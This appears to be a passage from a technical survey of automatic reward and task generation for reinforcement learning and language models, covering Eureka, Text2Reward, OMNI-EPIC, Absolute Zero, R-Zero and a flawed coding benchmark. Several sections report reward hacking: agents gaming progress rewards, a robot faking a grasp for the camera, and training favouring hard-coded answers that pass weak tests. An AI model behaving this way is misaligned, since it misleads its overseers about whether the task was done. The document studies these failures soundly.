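POET, which Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, generates objectives by changing the environment. It maintains a population of terrains, each paired with a two-legged walker learning to cross it. It periodically alters a terrain by adding stumps, widening gaps or making the ground rougher, and keeps the new terrain only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers and differs from earlier terrains. It also tests walkers on one another's terrains and replaces a terrain's walker when another does better. POET produced walkers that could cross terrains the same learning algorithm couldn't master from scratch. For the hardest terrains, gradually raising the difficulty towards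 the target also failed, so training on terrains outside that direct progression seems to have mattered.

POET generates environments but not objectives. Every walker has the same hand-written reward for moving forward without falling or wasting effort. Using one reward function for thousands of problems saves a lot of work when the goal is an agent that can walk on varied terrain, but it doesn't help train an agent for a different task, such as stopping to open a door.

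### Variety without preferences

The main objection to all these generators is that the skills they produce can be varied but useless. A robot in a kitchen could learn a hundred skills that a discriminator can tell apart, each breaking the plates in a different pattern. Washing the plates would count as just one more skill, or wouldn't count at all if the discriminator can't distinguish clean plates from dirty ones. Judging tasks by difficulty doesn't help, because breaking a plate into exactly four pieces is harder than washing it.

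Skill discovery can be defended as preparation for a task whose reward a person will supply later. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine analysed how good this preparation is in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describing each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. Every skill that maximises mutual information is the best policy for some reward that depends on the state. But there are at most as many distinct skills as states, and far more policies can be best for some reward, so the skills generally miss some of them.

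For example, suppose an agent can live in one of two rooms or pace back and forth between them through a corridor.

| Behaviour | Time in room A | Time in room B | Time in corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live in A | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Live in B | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Pace | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Two skills, one for each room, give a mutual information of 0.62. Adding pacing as a third, equally common skill lowers it to 0.43, because pacing looks like a mixture of the other two. The method therefore leaves it out. If a person then wants the agent to spend as much time as possible in the corridor, pacing is the right behavior, but the best learned skill keeps it there only half as long.

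The more favourable half of their result concerns learning the new task from the skills, instead of choosing one of them. Suppose adapting is harder the further the new behaviour is from the starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shares of time spent in each state. The average of the learned skills is then the starting point that makes adapting to the worst possible reward easiest. In the example, this average spends 45 per cent of the time in each room and 10 per cent in the corridor. Pacing is only 0.04 away from it, while staying in either room is 0.62 away. Any other starting point would be further from at least one of the rooms. The guarantee depends on this measure of difficulty, which only loosely matches how real learning algorithms behave.

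Preparing equally for every goal guards against the worst possible reward, but it wastes attempts when people want only a few of those goals. Suppose a world has a thousand possible goals, and people only ever ask for ten of them, all equally often. By Gupta and colleagues' formula, an explorer that treats all the goals alike needs a thousand attempts on average to find the right one, while an explorer that knows the ten needs ten. An explorer can't learn which ten from the world's dynamics. That information has to come from people, and language models, which learn from what people have written, later became one way to get it.

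## Language models that write reward functions, 2023–2026

A large language model learns to continue text that includes many task descriptions and a lot of program code, so it can turn a sentence about a task into a program that computes a reward. In the two-state world, an observer who watched a perfect demonstrator go to R could conclude only that R is worth at least as much as L. If the demonstrator says "be in R", a language model can write one line of code that returns 1 in R and 0 in L. This reward depends on the state, not the action that leads there, so it is still right after someone swaps the two actions.

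Instructions written as sentences can also leave things out. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the instruction "control the Ant to lie down" for a simulated four-legged robot. The instruction didn't specify which way up the robot should be, and it lay down the opposite way up from what the user wanted. Even a complete instruction gives only the goal, so most of this work uses the language model to write a dense reward.

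### How Eureka searches

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. For each task, their program goes through these steps:

1. It gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines the state and action variables, without any existing reward.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python. Each must also report its separate terms, such as one for distance and one for rotation. Some may crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
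3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each reward that runs.
4. A fitness function scores the trained agents, for example by their success rate or running speed.
5. The program takes the best reward and summarises its training in text, listing the value of each term and the fitness at several points. GPT-4 receives this summary with the code and writes 16 revised versions.

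The search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran it five times per task, which makes up to 400 trained agents.

The summary in step 5 matters because a low fitness score doesn't show what went wrong. If the summary shows that one term never changed during training, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. Without the summaries, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Revision also helped, since two rounds of 16 rewards did better than 32 first attempts.

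One printed example of these revisions is for a robot hand that turns an object. An early version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which encouraged the hand to keep its fingers away. A revision replaced this with a term that grows as the fingers approach. Another added an "angular velocity penalty" for objects that spin faster than 0.5, with the formula $\exp(-5(\text{speed}-0.5))$. Before weighting, this penalty is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.007 at 1.5, so spinning much faster is barely penalized. Ma and colleagues present readable code as an advantage over neural-network rewards, and it is, but a reader has to check the formulas as well as the names.

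### Against human experts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, comparing its rewards with those written by the benchmarks' designers. Nine tasks came with the simulator IsaacGym and 20 from a benchmark for a pair of robot hands. According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. In the detailed results, the 83 per cent corresponds to 24 tasks, all nine from IsaacGym and 15 of the two-handed ones, but this count includes tasks on which Eureka only matched the human reward.

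The comparison is biased in both directions. The designers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit their own rewards, which disadvantages Eureka. But Eureka could choose the best of up to 400 rewards, and the paper doesn't report how many the designers tried. Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka with the human reward in place of its first round. On every task they selected, the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka, even where the human reward was poor. They suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. This fits the mistakes that participants in Booth and colleagues' study made with just four numbers.

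The benchmarks' rewards might also have been in GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 might have reproduced them. Ma and colleagues reply that both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when that data ended. Their reply is convincing for the two-handed tasks, which date from 2022, but weaker for IsaacGym, whose paper appeared in August 2021 and whose walking robots had been standard test problems for years.

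The rewards themselves are better evidence against copying. On IsaacGym they correlated only weakly with the human rewards, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. A few were negatively correlated with the human rewards and did much better than them. Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka on a task that had no human reward, spinning a pen with a five-fingered hand. They first trained the hand to turn the pen to random orientations with a reward from Eureka, then used the same reward to train it on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The hand learned to spin the pen many times in a row, but it never completed a spin when trained with only one of the two stages.

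### A person instead of a score

Text2Reward uses GPT-4 to write a reward function from the user's instruction and an expert's compact description of the environment. The prompt may also include an expert's reward function for a similar task. Text2Reward runs the code and sends any error messages back to GPT-4 for correction. This reduces the share of faulty code from 10 per cent to almost none. The system has no fitness function to rank its rewards. After training an agent, it shows the user videos of the result. The user describes any faults in ordinary language, and GPT-4 revises the reward function.

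Even without this feedback, Xie and colleagues' rewards did about as well as or better than expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. On the door-opening task, one reward beat the expert's partly because it left out the last stage, in which the robot steadies the door. With less to learn, the agent learned faster, so its higher score doesn't mean that the reward describes the task better.

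Feedback made the largest difference on a task in which a robot arm stacks one cube on another. When GPT-4 started from an example reward, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 per cent. The improvement was smaller when it started without one. The researchers gave the feedback themselves. They looked only at videos and learning curves, but they knew what a reward function can do, so the experiment doesn't establish how well the method works for the non-experts it is meant for.

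Text2Reward trains one agent per round, so a run with two rounds of corrections trains three agents, while Eureka may train 400. But training took between half an hour and ten hours, and a person must be present at the end of each round. Eureka can run unattended once somebody has written the fitness function.

### More elaborate searches

Eureka keeps only the best reward from each round, so a useful term in the second-best reward is lost. Several later methods try to preserve such terms. Li and co-authors introduced one of them, R\*, in 2025. According to a brief description in *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), R\* exchanges parts between reward programs, using each program's syntax tree (its grammatical structure) to decide where to cut, and then uses preferences to tune the numbers in the programs.

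Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, store every reward in a tree, where each branch is a revision of the reward above it. To decide which reward to revise next, the program moves down the tree and at each fork takes the branch with the highest value of

$$\hat Q+\lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}}+v\right).$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the branch's fitness so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $N$ is the number of visits to it. The term $v$ is the language model's estimate of whether the reward could produce an expert agent. This estimate helps early on, when nearly every reward scores zero. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks during the search.

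Suppose one branch has a fitness of 1 after ten visits and another has 0.6 after one visit, with 11 visits to their parent. Leaving out $v$, the branches' values at $\lambda=0.5$ are 1.35 and 1.71, so the program explores the weaker branch. At $\lambda=0.1$ they are 1.07 and 0.82, so it chooses the stronger one. The language model then changes the reward's structure or weights, borrows terms from other successful rewards, reasons about the whole sequence of revisions, or writes a deliberately different reward.

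In Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, the search works on separate terms. The language model writes each term several times, and the program compares the versions as text and by meaning. Its uncertainty score is

$$U = 1-\max(S_{\text{text}},\,S_{\text{meaning}}),$$

where each $S$ measures similarity. Terms with high scores get more attention. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose promising settings, then tunes the numbers in each term separately. The score can't detect a mistake that every version shares. If all the versions of a driving reward make the crash penalty equally small, $U$ is zero. Tuning the terms separately also makes it harder to see how they interact, since a robot can satisfy a term for stability by standing still.

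Liu and colleagues' own method, MLREF, stores useful terms permanently in a pool of modules $m_k$. Each reward is a weighted sum of modules,

$$R(s,a)=\sum_k w_k\,m_k(s,a).$$

The weights combine the language model's judgement with the correlation between each module's reward and the agent's performance during training. A module that contributed nothing can still correlate with performance, because many quantities improve as an agent gets better. If all the new versions do much worse than the best so far, the program returns to the old pool.

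### Is the extra machinery worth it?

The published scores are hard to compare. Mo reports a success rate of 65.6 per cent on the 20 two-handed tasks, against 55.3 for Eureka, 56.9 for Text2Reward and 45.9 for human rewards, but doesn't name the language model or give the total number of agents trained. Gao and colleagues allowed every method the same number of rewards, 80 per IsaacGym task and 512 per two-handed task. With GPT-4o, their method averaged 2.68 on IsaacGym, compared with 2.00 for Eureka, on a scale where the sparse reward scores 0 and the human reward 1.

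Liu and colleagues reran Eureka and RF-Agent with the same newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and nearly equal numbers of trained agents. This is the closest to a like-for-like test, although Eureka had only a fifth of its original budget. The table adds an average that excludes the cabinet-opening task and a count of the tasks on which each method came first, both calculated from their scores.

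| Measure | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained in the search, per task | 80 | 80 | 81 |
| Average on seven IsaacGym tasks (human reward = 1) | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| The same average without the cabinet task | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| Average success on ten two-handed tasks | 66.4% | 65.1% | 70.8% |
| Best score, out of 17 tasks | 8 | 3 | 6 |

Liu and colleagues report a 25.2 per cent improvement over the best earlier method on IsaacGym, but that improvement depends on one task, opening a cabinet. MLREF does this reliably, which is a real achievement, and scores 0.997. The human reward scores 0.11 and the sparse reward 0.04, and normalisation divides by this small difference, which raises MLREF's score to almost 14. Without the cabinet task, Eureka has the highest average. The same task accounts for most of the gap in Gao and colleagues' test, where leaving it out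 changes the scores from 2.68 against 2.00 to 1.34 against 1.19.

The human and sparse scores in this comparison came from Gao and colleagues' paper, so the figures are more reliable for comparing the three methods with each other than as multiples of human performance. Each method also produced only one final reward per task. Liu and colleagues trained five agents on each reward, which measures how much results vary between training runs but not between searches for a reward. For example, Eureka's success rate at lifting a kettle averaged 44 per cent with a standard deviation of 38 points, and another search might have found a quite different reward.

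The language model seems to matter more than the search method. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o in MLREF, performance on three test tasks fell to an average of 41 per cent of its former level. When they instead removed the module pool, their main innovation, it fell to 73 per cent. On the task of twisting off a bottle cap, the success rate fell from 99 to 4 per cent with GPT-4o but stayed at 99 per cent without the pool. In Gao and colleagues' test of Eureka on the same task, which used the small model GPT-4o-mini and 512 rewards, Eureka did less than half as well as the human reward. In Liu and colleagues' rerun, it reached 99 per cent success with only 80 rewards.

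Better search did help when the language model was weak. With GPT-4o-mini on IsaacGym, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 and Eureka averaged 0.63. But with stronger language models, copying is again a possibility. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Flash came out at least about two years after both benchmarks, so Ma and colleagues' argument from dates doesn't apply to them.

A search can also choose a reward that scored well by chance. If 80 rewards were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed parts of MLREF. The weakened versions often chose rewards that did well in the search's short training runs but worse in the long final runs. The full method didn't have this problem on the three tasks tested. All these searches also need many rounds of training, a limit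 Gao and colleagues acknowledge for RF-Agent, although it finds better rewards.

### Rewarding progress without a search

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, avoid the search by asking for something that can do less damage if it is wrong. In a single request, GPT-4o divides the task into stages, such as "move to object" and "grasp object", and writes a function $\Phi(s)$ that estimates how much of the task is complete. The reward uses this progress estimate as a shaping potential:

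$$r=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+b\,\mathbf 1[\text{success in }s'],$$

where the bonus $b$ is paid only for success. By Ng and colleagues' shaping theorem, a poor progress function can slow down learning, but it can't make failure more valuable than success.

Rewarding the agent with the progress value itself lacks this protection. Suppose that in the two-state world, reaching R completes the task, gives a bonus of 1 and ends the run. The progress function gives 0.5 for L and 1 for R. An agent that receives the progress value at every step, plus the bonus, gets 2 by going to R but a discounted total of 5 by staying in L forever. With the formula above, going to R gives $0.9-0.5+1=1.4$, while each step in L gives $-0.05$.

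Zhang and colleagues found a similar failure when they used progress directly as the reward. The success rate rose and then fell, while the total reward kept rising. The agents had learned to collect a generated reward without doing the task, a case of reward hacking. Training remained stable with the shaping formula.

On two of the hardest tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the method succeeded nearly every time, while the other methods succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time. It also did better than the benchmarks' expert rewards on most tasks. The policy received a description of its current stage as an extra input, but the method still beat Text2Reward without it. That comparison is not quite fair to Text2Reward, because Zhang and colleagues reused its published rewards or generated new ones with its code, and don't mention any rounds of human feedback.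 They didn't compare their method with Eureka or RF-Agent, so it is unclear how one progress function would do against the best of 80 rewards.

### Rewards from pictures

A reward program can use only the variables that its environment provides. It can compare a cube's coordinates with a target, but it can't check whether a shirt looks neatly folded, because no variable records that. A real robot has camera images instead of exact coordinates, so when Xie and colleagues moved their trained agents to a real arm, they needed an image-segmentation model and a depth camera to estimate where the cubes were.

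A vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, can score the images directly. One approach turns an image $o$ and an instruction $l$ into vectors, using networks trained to give matching pairs similar directions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$r(o,l)=\frac{f(o)\cdot g(l)}{\|f(o)\|\,\|g(l)\|}.$$

*LIV* (2023), by several of Eureka's researchers, develops image and language representations for use as robot rewards. Another approach is to show a vision-language model an image or video and ask whether the robot succeeded, as in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023).

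These methods work without access to a simulator's variables, but Ma and colleagues object that most such models return only a number, which gives no reason for the judgement and is hard to correct. Liu and colleagues consider it prohibitive to query a large language model at every time step, and the same concern applies to large models that process images. Querying the model only at the end of each attempt takes less computation but makes the reward sparse again.

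A success detector can agree with human judges most of the time and still give most of its rewards to failures. Suppose it agrees with people on 95 per cent of both successes and failures, and an untrained agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts. In 10,000 attempts, the detector rewards 95 of the 100 successes and 495 of the 9,900 failures, so about five in six rewards go to failures. The agent can still learn if these errors are random, because a success is far more likely to be rewarded than a failure. But if the detector consistently rewards a particular kind of failure, the agent can learn to fail in that way.

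In 2017, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to human judges to be grasping it. A vision-language model that judges the same images could make the same mistake. Testing the model on old recordings might not reveal this, because they may contain few such tricks, so people also need to check its judgments of what the agent does after training.

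### Who supplies the score

In Eureka and its successors, as in Singh and colleagues' search, a person writes the fitness function and so decides what counts as success. In the benchmarks, the fitness function for every two-handed task correctly tests for success. The language model's remaining task is to write a reward function that guides the agent to success.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not match what people want, and that many open-ended tasks have none. They therefore let a person comment on the agent's behaviour, much as in Text2Reward. They used such comments to teach a simulated humanoid to run, then showed 20 people videos of this agent and of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the agent trained with human comments, although it ran a little more slowly. Its gait was steadier and looked safer, qualities the fitness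 function had not measured.

Both kinds of supervision take more time as the number of tasks grows. Xie and colleagues needed half an hour per training run for their quicker tasks. At that rate, trying 80 reward functions for one task takes 40 hours, and doing so for a thousand tasks would take about four and a half years on one machine. Faster simulators and more machines can shorten the training, but someone still has to write a fitness function for each task or watch the videos.

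## Systems that set their own tasks, 2023–2026

Eureka and Text2Reward start from a task that a person has chosen. A system that keeps learning without a person also has to propose tasks, check whether the agent did them, and decide which were worth doing. It can do some of these well and still fail at another. For example, it could propose moving a cup one millimetre to the left, then two, then three, and check every result perfectly, while the agent learned almost nothing that anyone wants. Before language models, goal generators could only counter this by favouring goals that were varied or of the right difficulty.

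### Leaving out the dull tasks

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, gave the decision about worth to a language model. Their method starts with learning progress, which measures how quickly the agent's success rate on a task is changing. A program keeps a fast and a slow running average of the success rate and takes the gap between them:

$$\text{progress}=|p_{\text{recent}}-p_{\text{gradual}}|.$$

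The full formula first adjusts both averages so that changes at low success rates count for more. The gap between them is zero for a task the agent always fails or always completes, and it reopens if the agent starts to forget a task. The agent practises most often where progress is greatest. A language model then receives a list of what the agent already does well and labels the other tasks as interesting or boring. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.

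One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. It had 15 real tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, and 90 numerical repeats, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. Another 1,023 tasks represented goals far too hard for the agent, which always failed them. If the other 105 tasks all showed equal progress, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would devote six sevenths of the practice to repeats. With the language model's labels, that share falls to 0.6 per cent. The figures in the table are medians over ten runs, and a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least a fifth of the time.

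| How the program chose tasks | Real tasks learned, out of 15 | All tasks learned | Average success on real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| Learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 | 78% |

The agents in the last row hardly practised the repeats but still learned more of them, presumably because an agent that reliably finds wood can find it seven times. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the three methods learned 1, 4 and 8 tasks.

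These results provide less evidence about how well the language model judges what is interesting, because the researchers decided which Crafter tasks counted as interesting and gave GPT-3 examples of how to choose in its prompt. GPT-3 then did almost as well as an oracle that supplied the right labels. It could apply a distinction people had already drawn, and it also recognised other kinds of padding, such as "gather wood" alongside "collect wood".

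In a simulated kitchen with no predefined list of tasks, GPT-4 proposed the tasks and wrote the success checks. For the task of slicing the potato with the knife, the check requires the agent to see the potato, then see the knife, and then the potato to be sliced, but it doesn't require the knife to be used. After a million steps, agents trained this way could do 13 tasks at least 60 per cent of the time. Agents trained on randomly generated tasks reached that rate on 2 tasks when learning progress guided the choice of tasks, and on none when it didn't. The count covers only tasks that came up in training, which favours a method that proposes easy ones, such as finding the coffee machine.

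### Writing the world as well as the task

The kitchen limited what GPT-4 could ask for. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had the language model write the environment too, as Python code for a physics simulator. Their program repeats these steps:

1. A language model reads some related tasks from an archive of past successes and failures, and describes a new task in words.
2. It writes code for the objects, their movements, the reward function and a separate success check. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to correct it.
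3. A further query compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive. The program discards the task if the answer is that it isn't interesting.
4. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, starting from the policy for the most similar task already solved.
5. The program runs the success check. After a failure, the language model changes the reward or simplifies the world, and the agent tries again. A task that still defeats the agent goes into the archive as a failure.

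The success check serves the same purpose as Eureka's fitness function. The agent doesn't train on the check, so it has less opportunity to exploit it. But here the same model writes both the reward and the check, so a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both.

Faldor and colleagues print the code of one generated environment, a construction site where a robot must put 15 pieces of debris into the right bins, one at a time, without hitting the vehicles. In the code, touching a piece counts as picking it up. The bins are solid blocks, and a piece counts as placed once it touches the right block, even if it rolls away afterwards. Nothing enforces the limit of one piece at a time, and a collision costs a point but doesn't affect the success check. A robot that shoved everything against the blocks and drove back to its starting place would pass. (No agent trained on this task. It comes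 from a run of 200 proposals in which the researchers skipped training and assumed success, to see how varied the tasks would become.)

They also made five shorter runs with training. In one of them, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the program discarded one as uninteresting. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks had no boxes. Removing either the archive or the requests for interesting tasks made the tasks less varied and lowered a progress score, which counts new, solved tasks that a language model rated as interesting. The system chose its tasks by a similar standard.

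Fifty people judged whether agents had completed their tasks, and their judgments matched the generated checks 72.7 per cent of the time. This is better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, but people and checks still disagreed in more than a quarter of cases. The participants did not judge whether the tasks were worth doing.

Some tasks, such as arranging boxes to look like an elephant, have to be scored from images, but the vision-language models that Faldor and colleagues tried in 2024 weren't accurate enough. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind agent for virtual worlds that gets both its tasks and its scores from another model. This makes some mistakes hard to notice. If the model mistakes a boulder for a house, it can set the task of going to the house and then reward the agent for reaching the boulder.

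### Problems that a computer can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, chose a domain where checking is much more reliable. A single language model proposes short Python programs and solves problems about them, and an executor, which runs the code, supplies the answers. Take a program that returns the smallest number in a list. It can serve in three kinds of problem:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the list 3, 1, 2 and has to predict the output, 1.
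- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 1 and has to find an input. The executor accepts any list whose smallest number is 1.
- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program, which the executor then tests on pairs the solver hasn't seen.

A proposed program enters training if it runs without errors, uses no packages from a list of risky ones and gives the same output twice. A program that returns the result of a fair coin toss would pass the last test half the time. The researchers supplied only one example, a function that returns its input.

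The proposer earns a reward that depends on $\bar r$, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A problem that the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns 0.75. The formula seems to favour problems that are almost impossible, but with few attempts these usually earn nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$ and it makes $n$ attempts, the average reward is

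$$(1-p)-(1-p)^n,$$

where the second term removes the cases in which every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a problem with a 1 per cent chance of success earns 0.07 on average, one with a 50 per cent chance earns 0.50, and the best is near 26 per cent, at 0.65.

The reward measures difficulty, which is only a stand-in for how much the solver would learn. Suppose a program scrambles its input thoroughly and returns a number from 0 to 3. A solver that can't follow the scrambling guesses right a quarter of the time, so the reward for this problem stays at about 0.65 however much the solver practises. Agents that seek out prediction error have the same weakness, because they can keep watching coin tosses that they will never learn to predict.

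The main tests used 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model from Alibaba. The benchmarks were sets of coding and maths problems written by people, and the overall score is the average of the coding and maths scores.

| Starting model | Training problems | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding version | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coding version | Self-proposed | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
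| Coding version | 22,000 human-made, coding (best of two) | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Coding version | 484,000 human-made, coding and maths | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| General version | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General version | Self-proposed | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| General version | 57,000 human-made, maths | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

Zhao and colleagues report that their best self-taught model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best earlier model, but the two started from different versions of Qwen2.5. When both models started from the same general version, the one trained on 57,000 human-made maths problems scored 1.8 points higher than the self-taught one. In maths, even the best self-taught model scored below three of the four maths-trained models. Still, practising only on code raised maths scores by an impressive 15 points, and nobody had to write any problems.

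When the researchers trained only the solver and left the proposer unchanged, the overall score of the general version fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the past examples that the proposer sees lowered the score by 3 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on varied, correctly marked problems rather than from learning to propose them. Training the proposer mattered more for agents that answer questions by searching. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a solver facing a fixed proposer soon earned about 0.9 of the possible reward and was no longer challenged, and training both together worked best.

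### Marking by majority vote

Most questions have no program that computes the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. It treats the solver's most common answer to each question as correct. The challenger's reward is highest for questions on which the solver is unsure. The training raised the scores of a model with 4 billion parameters by 6.5 points on maths benchmarks and 7.5 on general reasoning.

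The method spread quickly. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies it to search agents, and *MM-Zero* (2026) applies it to models that process images. In *MM-Zero*, a proposer describes a picture, a coder writes a program that draws it, and a solver answers questions about it, so training requires no photographs. *LongZero* (2026) extends training without human data to long documents.

The gains often didn't last. *R-Diverse* (2026) reran R-Zero on a 4-billion-parameter model and found that the model's average maths score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes the same pattern in several systems and explains it by proposers drifting towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes the decline to reward hacking by the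 proposer.

Invalid questions account for part of the decline. R-Zero keeps a question for training if between 30 and 80 per cent of the solver's answers agree. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check samples from each round, and by the fifth only 28 per cent of the questions that passed this filter were valid. The filter itself lowered the share of valid questions. If a question about change from a purchase leaves out the price, the solver's guesses scatter and perhaps half of them agree, so the question stays in. A clear question that the solver answers correctly nine times in ten is dropped. To test the effect of invalid questions, the researchers built two training sets of 1,273 questions, identical except that one contained 507 invalid questions and the other contained repaired versions of them. The comparison confirmed that invalid questions contribute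 to the decline. Because a language model judged validity, the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

A lack of variety in the questions probably contributes as well. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's questions stop becoming more varied early on, around the time the solver stops improving, and that the usual measures of variety don't detect this.

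Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the reward from the gate, the rule that decides which proposed tasks enter training. A strict gate kept training stable under every reward they tried, including one that rewards the solver just for agreeing with itself. Without the gate, none of these rewards kept it stable. They also found that when the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, training collapsed faster if the proposer had access to the true answers. Such a solver can get the full reward by answering "0" to every problem, and clean problems seem to make it learn a habit like this faster.

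Some systems have avoided this decline. *R-Diverse*'s own method, on the same model, was still improving after five rounds, when it scored 52.6. *RemoteZero* (2026), which trains models on geospatial reasoning, rose from 63.2 to 71.3 per cent in six rounds. The last round added only half a point, but improvement resumed when the researchers added new data. Five or six rounds are too few to show that a system could keep improving indefinitely, and errors can build up slowly. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model labels larger problems by combining its answers to smaller ones. In grid navigation, 99.1 per cent of these labels were right in the first round and 93.8 per cent in the twelfth. For tasks in the command language Bash, accuracy fell from 90.6 to 80.6 per cent in three rounds.

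### When the checker is wrong

A verifier for language models usually compares a final answer with a stored one, runs a program against unit tests, or has a model grade the work against a list of criteria called a rubric. Stored answers can be wrong, as in R-Zero. Unit tests can also be flawed because somebody has to choose what they test, even though a computer runs them.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that asks models to make changes taken from the history of real software projects. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, and withdrew the recommendation in July. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of these broken, or 27.4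 per cent of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's estimate is about 30 per cent. Neither group looked closely at the tasks the filter had passed, so more may be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by someone who audited the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

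The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A model with the higher score passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. Others may reward knowledge of the original solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

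A faulty test gives a wrong score in an evaluation like the one OpenAI audited, but when the test serves as a reward, it also changes the model. Random errors slow learning but don't change its direction, as with the success detectors for robots. If a verifier passes correct work with probability $a$ and incorrect work with probability $b$, a model that is right with probability $p$ receives an average reward of $b+(a-b)\,p$, which still rises with $p$ as long as $a$ is larger than $b$.

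The faults that OpenAI found are not random, because each test makes the same mistake every time:

| Fault | What it rewards in training |
|---|---|
| The test demands details that the task never mentions | Guessing or remembering the original code |
| The task leaves out a requirement that the test enforces | Guessing what the project's maintainers had in mind |
| The test checks too little | Incomplete work that covers the tested cases |
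| The task description contradicts the test | Ignoring the instructions |

If the only test for a sorting program is the list 3, 1, 2, a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 gets full marks. If programs that actually try to sort the list succeed only 60 per cent of the time, training will favour the one that always returns 1, 2, 3. An overly strict test may fail every attempt. This mostly wastes computation, because many training methods learn by comparing several attempts at the same task and learn nothing when all of them fail. The test does more damage when one attempt happens to use the function name it requires, because training then favours that attempt over others that may be just as good.

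A system that proposes its own tasks can make this worse. Suppose the solver always writes a correct program, but a hidden test accepts only one of four equally likely names for it. The solver passes a quarter of the time, so a proposer with Absolute Zero's reward would earn about as much as it can from this task and would learn to propose more tasks like it. Absolute Zero largely avoids the problem because its answers come from running the proposed program.

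Rubrics extend training to work with no exact answer, such as an essay, but the grader can misjudge any criterion. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that a model judge's competence limits the rewards it can give. *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge alongside the challenger and the solver, using pairs of better and worse answers defined in advance. This may keep the judge from falling behind the solver, though its standard for a better answer still depends on those pairs.

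### Who decides what is worth doing?

| System | Proposes the task | Checks success | Decides worth |
|---|---|---|---|
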